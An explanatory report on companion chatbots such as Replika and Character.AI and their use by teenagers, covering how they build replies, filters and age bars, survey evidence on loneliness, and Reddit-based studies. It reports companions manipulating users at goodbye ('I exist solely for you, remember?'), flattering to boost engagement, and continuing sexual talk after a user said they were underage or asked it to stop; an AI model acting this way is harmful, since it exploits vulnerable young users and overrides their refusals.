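# Companion chatbots and isolated teenagers: what the evidence shows about use and about safety restrictions

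## What companion chatbots are and how they keep a relationship going

A companion chatbot is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing social relationship rather than for completing tasks. The user talks, usually by text, with a character who acts as a friend, partner, confidant or fellow player in a story, and can return to the same character the next day. The best known are Replika and Character.AI. Many teenagers (aged 13 to 17) use them, some because they are lonely. Families have sued companies over the deaths of teenage users, and platforms have responded by filtering conversations, limiting time and barring minors. It is easy to confuse evidence about how using a companion affects a young person's wellbeing with evidence about how restricting its use does.

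*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) traces chatbots back to ELIZA and other early programs that followed fixed rules. Large language models don't need a script, because they learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. One model can play almost any character from a short written description, and keep it up for as long as the user wants to talk.

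### Companions and general-purpose chatbots

Companions differ from assistants such as ChatGPT mostly in purpose. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), companions exist to support a long-term bond and have no particular task to finish, and they reply with empathy where assistants stay neutral.

People also find comfort in general-purpose chatbots, often without looking for it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, give the example of a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. The chatbot replies sympathetically, and next time the worker may start by venting. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude report that about 3% of interactions involve emotional support, a small share of a very large total. In a US survey, around a quarter of users had turned to AI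 for emotional support at some point. Shi and colleagues conclude that regulators should focus on how people use a chatbot, not on its product category.

A chatbot's design probably also affects how close users feel to it. In a study that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, and only family ranked higher. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Some of this gap must come from differences between the two groups, because the Replika users had chosen a relationship app and stayed with it.

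### Replika and Character.AI

Replika gives each user one companion, which the user names and keeps for months or years. Luka, a San Francisco company, released Replika in 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died, and noticed how readily people confided in it. Replika is free to start, and Luka makes money from a subscription that adds features such as voice calls and a romantic relationship setting. De Freitas puts the number of users at 2.5 million. The first major restriction came in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children, and Luka removed erotic roleplay.

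Character.AI users create and publish characters, and can talk to as many as they like. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) describes a catalogue that includes public figures, therapists, trip planners and a character that is cheese. Ma and colleagues report 18 million characters by 2025, which users find through search, trending lists and categories such as "Fantasy". Much of the activity is roleplay, in which user and chatbot speak as characters in a shared story. The company calls itself an AI entertainment business, so "companion" fits some uses of it better than others.

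Noam Shazeer and a fellow engineer from Google founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened a public test version in the autumn of 2022. The company's court papers, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), refer to a "4-year lifespan as an active platform", which fits the 2022 date, though some accounts say it launched in 2021. Blake and colleagues report that Shazeer planned to "launch something general, and let people find the use cases". The company raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). It introduced its first major restriction on young users in December 2024, after lawsuits, when it moved under-18s to a separate and more cautious model.

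Published counts of Character.ai's users vary widely. De Freitas gives 28 million active users, and Blake and colleagues give more than 20 million a month. The newest figure, from a sworn declaration that the chief executive filed in October 2026, is about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on the platform. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, notes that the declaration does not specify whether the company measured these figures before or after it barred under-18s from open-ended chat (free conversation with a character, without a script or menu) in late 2025. The lower number could therefore reflect the loss of teenagers, a general decline, or a different way of counting.

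According to the same declaration, subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in August 2026 and advertising brought in $2.5 million, up from about $0.5 million thirteen months earlier. Total revenue that month was roughly 44 cents for each of the 12 million users. Most users evidently pay little or nothing, and the company earns money from them by showing them advertisements. The longer they stay, the more advertisements it can show. The company was still losing $8–9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy that October, though *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that will keep the platform running.

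### How a message becomes a reply

Suppose a user has spent three weeks talking with a chatbot character called Captain Mara in a story set on a cargo ship. One night the user types that they have failed an exam, can't face going home, and want to stay on the ship.

The language model that will write Mara's answer retains nothing from the previous evening, so with each new message the app has to send all the information it needs about her, the ship and the user. Engineers call this text the prompt. Mara's creator supplied the first part: a name, a description, a longer definition and a greeting. The app adds the rest, which Groeneveld's *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, the Chinese translation of a Character.AI engineering post, lists as pinned memories, the user's adopted persona and attributes, the type of chat and the whole conversation so far. It also lists any experiments the company is running,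 so the prompts for two people talking to the same character may be built differently. Character.AI assembles billions of prompts a day.

A prompt has a maximum length, the context window, which engineers measure in tokens (pieces of words, about three-quarters of an English word each). When a conversation outgrows the window, the app must leave some text out. According to *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a developer guide from Chai, another companion app, Chai always keeps the character's persona in the prompt and drops the creator's sample dialogue as the real conversation grows. The guide's default window is only 512 tokens. If the persona takes 150 of those and each message about 60, there is room for six messages. Current models accept far more text, but a relationship that runs for months will eventually exceed any fixed window, and the app must then select which parts to send to the model.

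The model now writes a draft, one token at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next token is, and the software picks one of the more likely ones, partly at random. In this draft, Mara grumbles, clears a bunk and asks what went wrong in the exam.

A filter checks the draft before the user sees it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces Character.AI guidelines that describe automated moderation, human review, and "filters and limits" in the models themselves. Automated filters of this kind are usually separate, smaller models that score text for categories such as sexual content or self-harm and block it if a score exceeds a threshold. Mara's draft passes, so it appears on the screen. It also joins the conversation history, so tomorrow's prompt will include the bunk.

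### The same message when the filter fires

If the user sends the same message again, the second draft may differ because the software chooses words partly at random. If the captain now recalls a shipmate who killed himself after bad news, the filter scores the draft as suicide content and withholds it, and the user gets a notice instead of Mara's answer. RoboRhythms' *Character AI Filters are Ruining the Fun* quotes the wording: "Sometimes the AI generates a reply that doesn't meet our guidelines." The user can report the decision as a mistake or try for another reply.

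The user in this example broke no rule. The filter blocked the model's draft, and a slightly different draft would have passed. But the user saw the character vanish after they disclosed something painful. A stricter threshold would catch more dangerous replies but also cause more interruptions like this one. Companies have to set the threshold without knowing which users are playing and which are in trouble.

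A filter can also block a user's message before it reaches the model. According to ConductAtlas, the user then sees the notice "Your message may not meet our community guidelines and wasn't sent". Training can also make the model itself likely to write a refusal, a reply in which the chatbot declines to continue a topic, role or conversation. In that case there may be no notice. Mara might change the subject, or drop the accent and suggest talking to a counsellor, and the user has no good way to tell whether the reply is part of the story or a result of company policy.

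### What makes the companion a steady presence

A companion chatbot's most obvious feature is that it answers within seconds at any hour. Shi and colleagues note that people often need support when friends are least able to give it, late at night or just after a quarrel.

Memory also helps keep a relationship going, and companies sell it. *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature* (Wang, 2025) reported that Character.AI opened its "chat memories" to all users in May 2025. Anyone could write down key facts for a character to use, though perfect recall was not guaranteed. Later tools let users pin important messages, and also collected facts about characters and their relationships automatically. Paying subscribers got twice as many pins, according to Blockchain News.

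The character's voice stays fairly constant because its description goes into every prompt. The underlying model also shapes the voice, so an update can make a familiar character sound very different. Character.AI seems to have taken this into account when it released a new roleplay model in September 2026. New chats start on the new model, while existing chats stay on the model the user had chosen, according to *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026).

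A companion chatbot also requires little in return. Telling a friend about a failed exam risks embarrassment or judgement, and the friend may have problems of their own. A chatbot rarely criticises, and the user doesn't have to support it in turn. Shi and colleagues add a commercial reason for this agreeableness, which is that companies that optimise for time spent and return visits end up training models to flatter and affirm.

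Some companions do make demands, though, by acting as if they had needs. De Freitas argues that users then have two reasons to stay, because logging off means giving up a source of comfort and also seems like abandoning someone who is upset. An audit of five major companion platforms found emotionally manipulative replies to goodbyes on all of them, including "I exist solely for you, remember?" Character.AI also sends users emails from new characters to draw them into more conversations, which Blake and colleagues class as growth hacking.

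None of these features is harmful by itself, and most would be welcome in a friend. Together, though, they may encourage emotional dependence, in which a user relies on the chatbot to manage their feelings and experiences distress or loss of control when it is unavailable.

### Kinds of guardrail

A guardrail is any restriction on what a chatbot says, for how long, or to whom. The main kinds are:

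- A content filter blocks messages or replies on forbidden topics.
- A crisis message gives a helpline or other source of help when the user mentions suicide or self-harm.
- A non-human reminder tells the user that the chatbot is not a person.
- A time limit caps daily use or interrupts a long session.
- An ended conversation closes a chat so that the user cannot continue it.
- An age bar keeps people under a set age out of an app or one of its features.

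A filter spoils one reply in a relationship that otherwise continues, while an age bar ends the relationship, so we can learn very little about the effect of age bars from evidence that filters don't much bother teenagers. An age bar works only as well as the platform's age assurance, the methods it uses to estimate or check whether someone is an adult. Character.AI's terms have long set a minimum age of 13, or 16 in Europe, but Blake and colleagues describe the enforcement as weak because a child could sign up with a false age.

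### Loneliness, isolation and two ways to misread them

Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the relationships they have and those they want. Social isolation means having few contacts with other people, whether or not one feels lonely. A teenager with a busy group chat can still be very lonely. A companion chatbot could plausibly ease a teenager's loneliness while their number of human contacts stays the same or falls, and this would look like a success in a study that measured only loneliness.

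The usual measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire from the University of California, Los Angeles. Its current full version has 20 questions, such as "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Respondents answer each on a four-point scale from "never" to "always", for a total between 20 and 80. Large surveys often use a three-question version about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. The main alternative, the De Jong Gierveld scale, has versions of 11 and 6 statements, such as "I miss having people around". Researchers measure isolation by counting social contacts. On the Lubben Social Network Scale, designed for older adults, respondents report how many relatives and friends they see or hear from at least once a month.

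Psychologists wrote these items when they could assume that companionship meant people, or perhaps a pet. Someone who talks to Captain Mara every night might truthfully report no lack of companionship but still miss having people around, and so could score as less lonely on one scale than on the other.

Selection means that lonely people are more likely to choose companion chatbots, which can make the chatbots look like the cause of loneliness. If selection is strong enough, users will score as lonelier than non-users even when the chatbots have no effect on anyone.

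Displacement means that time with a chatbot replaces time spent with people, sleeping or doing schoolwork. How much the user loses depends on what they would otherwise have done. An evening with a chatbot might replace going out with friends for one teenager and watching videos alone for another.

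## Surveys: how many teenagers use companions, and are they lonelier?

The most quoted figure about teenagers and companion chatbots is that 72% of American teenagers have used one. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families and campaigns on children's safety online. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 for the report between 30 April and 14 May 2025. According to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 719 of them came from a panel that NORC recruits at random, and 341 from a panel that people choose to join. People who sign up to answer online surveys probably spend more time online than average, and weighting the answers only partly corrects for that.

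NORC defined AI companions for respondents as "digital friends or characters" that a person can message or speak to at any time. It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, but the definition also covered ChatGPT and Claude when people use them as companions. It excluded tools that just answer questions, such as homework helpers. NORC then asked, "How often do you interact with AI companions?" Of the respondents, 72% had done so at least once, 52% did so at least a few times a month, about a third at least a few times a week, and 13% every day.

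Common Sense Media called companion use "mainstream teen behavior" in its press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), but far fewer teenagers reported anything resembling a relationship. When NORC asked how teenagers used or viewed companions, 33% of the whole sample chose at least one social use. That includes 18% who practised conversation, 12% who wanted emotional or mental health support, 12% who did roleplay, 9% who treated the companion as a friend or best friend, and 8% who used it for romance or flirting. More than half of the teenagers who had used a companion therefore reported no social use. The most common answer, at 46%, was that it was a tool or program.

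### How the definition moves the figure

A few months later, the Pew Research Center surveyed American teenagers about chatbots in general. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 answered online between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Nearly a third used a chatbot every day. Pew's report, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), found that 64% used chatbots at all.

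These two results are hard to reconcile at face value. Companion chatbots are one kind of chatbot, so the share of teenagers who have used a companion can't be larger than the share who have used any chatbot. Some of the gap could come from the samples, or from the difference between having ever tried something and using it now. The most likely explanation is that many teenagers in the Common Sense survey counted ordinary conversations with ChatGPT as companion use. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* cites a caution from the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi that the figures may be inflated if respondents had any chatbot in mind.

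Common Sense Media's newest survey doesn't show how many teenagers use companions, because it combines them with other chatbots. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the organisation's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, covers 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of the teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. Nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. The 77% can't be compared with the previous year's 72% to measure growth in companion use.

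The table shows how far the answer depends on what counts.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026 | US teenagers | Ever used AI in free time | 77% |
| Robb and Mann, 2025 | US, 13–17 | Ever used an "AI companion", broadly defined | 72% |
| Pew, 2025 | US, 13–17 | Uses any chatbot | 64% |
| Robb and Mann, 2025 | US, 13–17 | Any social use of a companion | 33% |
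| Pew, 2025 | US, 13–17 | Uses Character.AI | 9% |
| Robb and Mann, 2025 | US, 13–17 | Treats a companion as a friend or best friend | 9% |

Survey results agree more closely when the question names a specific activity. In the Common Sense survey, 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which draws on the same autumn survey as its earlier report, found that 12% of teenagers had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation. McBain and colleagues' *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 and found that 13% had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. The share was 22% among those aged 18 to 21, so it must have been lower among the younger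 respondents. Most of those who asked for advice did so at least monthly, and 93% found it helpful.

A reasonable estimate for 2025 is that about one American teenager in ten used a dedicated companion app or treated a chatbot as a friend, and that a similar share sought emotional support from one. That is still a lot of teenagers, but far fewer than 72%. A policy that bars teenagers from companion apps would affect closer to one in ten of them.

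The estimate may already be out of date. A separate Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, run in March 2026, found that 86% used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day (Common Sense Media, 2026). Of the users, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with an AI program, and 40% had practised conversations or social skills with one. Emotional use may have grown quickly over the winter, but "discussed feelings or personal problems" is also a broader description than "emotional support" and could include a teenager who once asked how to apologise to a friend.

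The way researchers recruit children could bias the results in the opposite direction. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census AI Use by Tweens and Teens 2026* (2026) explains that the polling firm invited young people through parents on its panel, and that the children then filled in the questionnaire themselves online. Parents who worry about AI may be more or less willing than others to pass the invitation on, and a teenager who thinks a parent might see the answers has some reason not to mention a romantic chatbot companion.

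Pew finished the interviews behind its 9% figure for Character.AI before the company imposed its largest restriction, barring under-18s from open-ended chat in late 2025. The figure can serve as a baseline for measuring the restriction's effect, but it doesn't measure how many teenagers use the app now.

### A third of young people in 16 countries

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published the largest recent survey on 17 November 2026. Respondents were aged 15 to 22, so many were adults. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports 15,925 respondents in 16 countries, surveyed from 28 May to 21 August. Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries, while interviewers met randomly selected people face to face in the other two.

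*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% of these young people had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. The headline version of the last figure, that a third "had an AI companion", suggests a continuing relationship, but using AI as a companion could mean doing so for a single evening. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third said they had an AI companion, and most of those people found it easier to open up to than certain friends or family members.

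The results varied widely between countries. Respondents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom were the least interested in AI, with only 20% using it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Nearly half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% in Poland did. In most countries the most common rating was medium. Gallup's researchers advised caution in comparing these ratings with ratings of human friends, since people may expect less from a chatbot.

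### Do companion users have friends?

The Gallup figures suggest that most companion users have a close friend they see in person, which doesn't fit well with the common picture of a teenager with nobody to talk to. Across the countries, a median of 93% of respondents had such a friend, so in the typical country only about 7% did not. If 33% of people in that country had used AI as a companion, and everyone without an in-person friend were among them, they would still make up only about a fifth of the companion users.

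Having one close friend is a low bar, though, and doesn't tell us whether the friendship is any good. Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the same study, reports that 41% of respondents rated their in-person friendship as high in support and closeness, and that only 4% had close digital friendships without an in-person friend. For most young people, online relationships seem to add to offline ones. Gallup's researchers cautioned that they couldn't tell whether AI companionship supplements or replaces human relationships.

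American teenagers gave similar answers in the Common Sense survey, where 80% of companion users said they spent more time with friends than with companions, 13% spent about equal time, and 6% spent more time with the companion. The 6% is only about 45 of the 758 users. These results are reassuring about extreme cases, but they are weaker evidence about whether companions displace time with friends. A teenager who went from seeing friends twenty hours a week to ten, and now talks to a chatbot for five, would still be in the 80%.

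What teenagers discuss with companions may matter more than how many hours they spend with them. A third of companion users had at least once talked to a companion instead of a real person about something important or serious, though about half of those had done so only once or twice. Whether that is a loss depends on who they would have talked to otherwise, such as a parent who would have listened or a friend who would have spread the story.

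Robb and Mann also reported that 67% of teenagers found conversations with AI companions less satisfying than conversations with friends. NORC put the question to the whole sample, so this figure, which people often cite as evidence that teenagers aren't fooled by companions, includes the 28% who had never used one. If all of those non-users answered "less satisfying", the share among teenagers who had used a companion would be about 54%. The true share for that group is probably between 54% and 67%.

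### Are companion users lonelier?

Young people who use chatbots as companions report more loneliness in the surveys that compare them with other young people. Gallup found this among respondents who used AI as a friend. In *Are Lonely Youngsters Turning to Chatbots for Companionship?*, Herbener and Damholdt (2025) surveyed 1,599 high-school students in Denmark. The small group who used chatbots for social and emotional support reported more loneliness than students who didn't use chatbots, and felt less supported by the people around them.

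The Danish comparison is helpful because it separates supportive conversation from chatbot use in general. Loneliness was associated with seeking support, which suggests that the purpose of the conversation matters. An association with any chatbot use might instead have reflected screen time, or students who do their homework alone asking ChatGPT for help. But few students sought support from chatbots, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

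Gallup found a large loneliness gap for a broader measure, digital attachment, which combined the time people spent on their most-used platform, how often they were online in bed at night, and how often they felt lost without a phone. Of people with very high attachment, 42% were markedly lonely, compared with 20% of those with low attachment. The shares with symptoms of moderate or severe anxiety or depression were 51% and 23%. Some companion users are presumably among the highly attached, and their loneliness might have as much to do with their general phone habits as with the chatbot.

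Teenagers rarely give loneliness as a reason for using companions. NORC asked companion users why they used them and let them choose up to three answers. Entertainment came first at 30%, then curiosity about the technology at 28%. Only 6% chose "It helps me feel less lonely", compared with 17% who chose having someone always available and 14% who chose not being judged. The loneliness figure is low partly because the survey defined users loosely, counting anyone who had tried Character.AI once out of curiosity. Embarrassment may also have lowered it, since a lonely teenager might find it much easier to choose "they're always available when I need someone to talk to", which describes nearly the same situation.

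### How selection could produce the whole gap

If lonely teenagers are more likely to try companions, users can be much more likely than non-users to be lonely, even if companions have no effect on loneliness. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely teenagers and a quarter of the other 800 try a companion. That makes 300 users, 100 of them lonely, and 700 non-users, 100 of them also lonely. A survey of this group would find that 33% of users are lonely, compared with 14% of non-users.

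Now suppose that companions help, and that 20 of the 100 lonely users stop being lonely. Then 27% of users would be lonely, still nearly twice the share among non-users. If companions instead made 20 of the other users lonely, the share would be 40%. In either case, a newspaper could correctly report that companion users are much lonelier than their peers. These numbers are invented, but in any such survey, a researcher who sees only the final percentages can't work out the effect of companions without knowing how lonely the users were when they started.

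Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing users with non-users who are alike in other ways, including their home lives. In Gallup's results, young people with comfortable household finances, a consistently safe home and a strong relationship with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than people in the opposite circumstances, after adjustment for other factors. A teenager who feels unsafe at home could easily be both lonelier and more inclined to confide in a chatbot. Unless researchers ask about home life, they may blame the companion for loneliness that comes from problems at home.

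Pinterest supported the study through its Impact Fund, and a finding that home matters more than online habits is convenient for a social media company. Other researchers therefore have good reason to repeat the analysis, but the funding is a poor reason to dismiss it, especially as the same study linked frequent short-video scrolling to lower wellbeing.

### What Replika users credited it with

Some of the earliest evidence in favour of companions comes from *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024), which surveyed 1,006 university students aged 18 or over who had used Replika for more than a month. On the De Jong Gierveld loneliness scale, 90% were lonely and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. They also reported fairly high social support, which fits Gallup's description of companion users as having friends but still feeling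 lonely. Many used Replika as both a friend and a therapist.

Thirty of the students, or 3%, said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports make it plausible that a companion has helped some people at a very dangerous moment, and that taking companions away could seriously harm a few users even if most would hardly notice.

We can't tell from these reports how often Replika stops suicidal thoughts. The 3% isn't a success rate, because the other 97% includes students who had no suicidal thoughts. Suicidal thoughts also often pass without a chatbot, and Maples and colleagues had no comparison group of similar students who didn't use Replika. The sample also left out people who quit the app within weeks, perhaps because it upset them, and anyone who had died. To judge the overall effect on suicide risk, we would also need to know how many users got worse.

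Asking people whether something helped has a general limitation, because they can judge whether it brought relief that night much more easily than whether it improved their life over the year. In the Gallup study, young people who scrolled through online content when lonely found it about as helpful as others found seeing a friend in person. Yet scrolling short videos was the only online activity associated with lower life evaluations after adjustment. The same limitation applies to the 93% who told McBain and colleagues that AI advice had helped.

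### Which came first

Gallup's researchers acknowledged that they couldn't determine whether young people turn to AI because they are lonely, whether AI companionship changes their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain both. A larger survey taken at a single point in time would measure the gap between users and non-users more precisely, but it wouldn't show what causes the gap.

More than one of these explanations could also be true of the same person. A teenager might start talking to a companion after a friendship ends, feel better for a month, and then stop answering messages from their remaining friends. A researcher who surveyed this teenager in the first month would find a lonely person getting comfort, while one who did so six months later might find a heavy user with few friends.

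Asking teenagers how lonely they were before they started using companions would help only a little, because people who feel low tend to remember the past as worse than it was. Researchers need to measure loneliness before use begins or changes, then measure it again in the same people, as some have begun to do with repeated surveys.

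## What teenagers say in interviews and forum posts

In interviews and forum posts, teenagers describe things that surveys leave out, such as what they were looking for the first night they used a companion chatbot and why they later wanted to stop. These accounts can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

Interviews are useful because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions and confirm a participant's age. Two recent studies come close to covering teenagers who use companion chatbots. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) includes one-hour interviews with 18 Americans who used apps such as Replika or Character.AI, but all of them were adults. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) includes interviews with 15 Chinese middle-school students, but the questions were about trust in chatbots generally. Much of the detailed evidence about teenagers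 and companion chatbots comes instead from what teenagers post on the public forum site Reddit and the group chat service Discord.

### From 895,600 posts to 3,930

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit forums about AI. A keyword search reduced these to 9,884. The researchers gave each post points for terms that suggested attachment, overuse, isolation and similar subjects, with extra points for combinations such as attachment and distress.

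The researchers then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to classify whether the writer of each post was probably aged 13 to 17. A stated age was strong evidence, and mentions of exams, teachers or parental control also counted, but slang alone wasn't enough. This left 6,511 posts. The researchers removed duplicates, very short posts and posts that had been deleted. They then had the model copy out relevant passages and kept only those that matched the original word for word, which left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 people. A clustering program grouped similar quotations into topics, and two of the researchers read and labelled the topics and sorted them into seven themes. About 38% of the quotations fitted no topic and were left out of the themes.

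The researchers tested the age judgement on 1,000 posts. Its precision was 0.954, meaning that 95.4% of the posts it accepted really counted as teenagers' posts. Its recall was 0.740, meaning that it found 74% of the teenagers' posts in the test. Together with the overall accuracy of 90.8%, these rates imply roughly the following counts:

| | Model accepted | Model rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
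| Teenager's post | 230 | 81 | 311 |
| Other post | 11 | 678 | 689 |
| Total | 241 | 759 | 1,000 |

The model wrongly included very few posts but missed about a quarter of those by teenagers. The missed posts probably differ from the ones it found, because the model identified teenagers partly by their references to homework and parents. It would more easily identify someone who was failing exams because of a chatbot than someone of the same age who only mentioned enjoying a pirate story. The collection therefore probably overstates how often companions interfere with school.

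The model's error rates may also have been higher in practice than in the test. It accepted 24% of the test posts but 66% of the real candidates. If its error rates had stayed the same, teenagers would have to have written about 89% of the candidates, which is hard to believe because some came from forums about ChatGPT and Replika. The share of adults in the final collection could be well above 5%. Nobody verified ages at any stage, so a 19-year-old student who complained about exams and a strict father could easily have passed as 16.

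The search also favoured posts about problems. Its terms included "ruining my life", "no real friends" and "crying over chatbot", and the instructions for copying out passages gave priority to dependence, distress and difficulty stopping. Posts by teenagers who had simply enjoyed using a chatbot were unlikely to be included. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that their counts don't show how common any experience is. The posts are more useful for showing what kinds of experience exist and how users connect those experiences.

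### What users valued

The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the writers, so the examples here give the sense of what people wrote and not their words.

Many users valued getting comfort at any hour. One described a chatbot that served as therapist, friend, partner and listener and never asked for anything in return. Another liked getting support at once, without waiting for permission or an appointment. Not needing permission probably matters more to teenagers than to adults, who can usually see a counsellor without explaining themselves to a parent.

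Users also valued freedom from judgement. Some could say things to a chatbot because no real person was there to think less of them, and some used that privacy to try out an identity. One Character.AI user found it less awkward to test different pronouns in a chat than with another person, and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit them. Fiction could make it even easier to open up. One user found it easier to write a scene about a character panicking than to tell someone about their own panic.

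Others rehearsed hard conversations. One practised romantic talk with a character and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another user got most of what they wanted from a chatbot and then found that real people struggled to meet their expectations. A patient, attentive chatbot could plausibly encourage human contact or make it less satisfying, and these posts don't show which is more common.

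### What troubled them

Users repeatedly mention losing sleep and neglecting schoolwork. One used the chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept using the chatbot instead of revising for upcoming exams. A third did well in several hard classes but felt no happiness about it because they were still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke, an effect that grades alone would not show.

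The largest theme, with 1,730 posts, covers moral, social and academic problems. It includes topics that have little to do with companionship, such as using AI to write schoolwork and getting around AI detectors, so the number of posts is a poor measure of how much trouble companions cause.

Some users complain that chatbots made conversations sexual when they didn't want that. One user set up a character as a parent, and the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. Another told a flirting character that they were underage, and it continued with sexual language. A third told the chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would continue. Namvarpour and colleagues worry that teenagers may learn from such exchanges that a refusal is negotiable. The concern is reasonable, but the posts don't show how these users later treated other people.

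A few accounts are stranger. One user was starting to resemble the characters they played more than they were comfortable with. This may be fairly ordinary, since teenagers have always borrowed mannerisms from people and characters they admire. Another user sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. That is more worrying, though it is impossible to judge how often it happens.

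Some users felt guilty about leaving. One felt bad about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, which they knew wasn't real. Another kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable, so the company was earning money from the user's attachment.

### Why the relationship feels mutual

According to Namvarpour and colleagues, users can feel guilty towards a companion they know is a program because of perceived reciprocity, the sense that it gives something back. The researchers propose that three features produce this sense.

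Captain Mara, the invented character from the cargo ship, illustrates all three. When the user types that they have failed an exam, she asks about it. Her reply fits what they just wrote, which the researchers call contingent communication. The next evening she mentions the bunk she cleared, which gives the relationship a shared past, or relational continuity. She also grumbles in a recognisable voice and seems to have opinions, so there seems to be another person in the conversation, which is called perceived subjectivity.

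A modern companion chatbot can answer the user, has a lasting biography, and remembers its history with the user. It can also switch from friend to parent to partner. Older kinds of company lacked at least one of the first three features. A character in a novel can have a rich personality but can't answer a reader. The early chatbot ELIZA could answer, but it had no lasting biography and no memory of its history with the user.

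A user who knows exactly what Mara is can still receive a fitting reply, recall last night's conversation and recognise her voice, so none of the three depends on a false belief. This may be why users felt guilt, grief or distress even though they knew the chatbot was artificial. Reminders that the chatbot isn't human may therefore do little for these users, although the study didn't test any.

Knowing that a chatbot is artificial could even add to a teenager's distress. In an earlier study by the same research group, one teenager felt anxious when away from a bot and then felt bad while chatting because it was fake. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 11,083 posts about AI on Reddit's main forum for teenagers and found a similar reaction. One teenager felt appreciated after repeatedly seeking support from ChatGPT and Gemini, but concluded that "it's just artificial connection"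 and compared it to talking to a mirror.

The account of perceived reciprocity is still a proposal. The researchers built it from the posts it explains, and they don't claim that reciprocity alone causes attachment. Experiments could test it, though. If a shared past matters as much as they think, users should become less attached to a companion without memory than to an otherwise identical one that remembers them.

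### Why teenagers start, and why they try to stop

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, examined fewer posts more closely. It covers 318 posts by 291 people on Reddit's Character.AI forum between January 2023 and April 2025. The researchers again used GPT-4o mini to identify posts by teenagers, but told it to accept only those it could identify with very high certainty. It accepted 497 of 5,535 posts (9%), and the researchers then removed irrelevant ones by hand. The smaller collection is therefore probably more reliable for teenagers in particular, while the larger one covers a wider range of apps and experiences. Both lean towards posts about problems. The keywords for the smaller one, for example, included "addict", "obsess", "unhealthy" and "quit".

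Most of the 318 posts gave no reason for starting. Where they did, comfort was much more common than fun:

- 39 posts described Character.AI as a way of coping with stress or hardship.
- 24 mentioned loneliness or social isolation.
- 13 mentioned support with mental health.
- 10 mentioned a creative outlet.
- 8 mentioned entertainment or boredom.

Some teenagers wanted a chatbot to take the place of a particular person missing from their lives. Several created parent characters because their own parents were absent or unkind, and one started using a chatbot after a girlfriend broke up with them.

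In the Common Sense survey, by contrast, users gave entertainment as a reason most often, and few mentioned loneliness. Both results could be right if most teenagers try companions for fun and those who come for comfort are more likely to struggle later. But the same pattern would appear if unhappy teenagers were more likely to write about their use on a forum.

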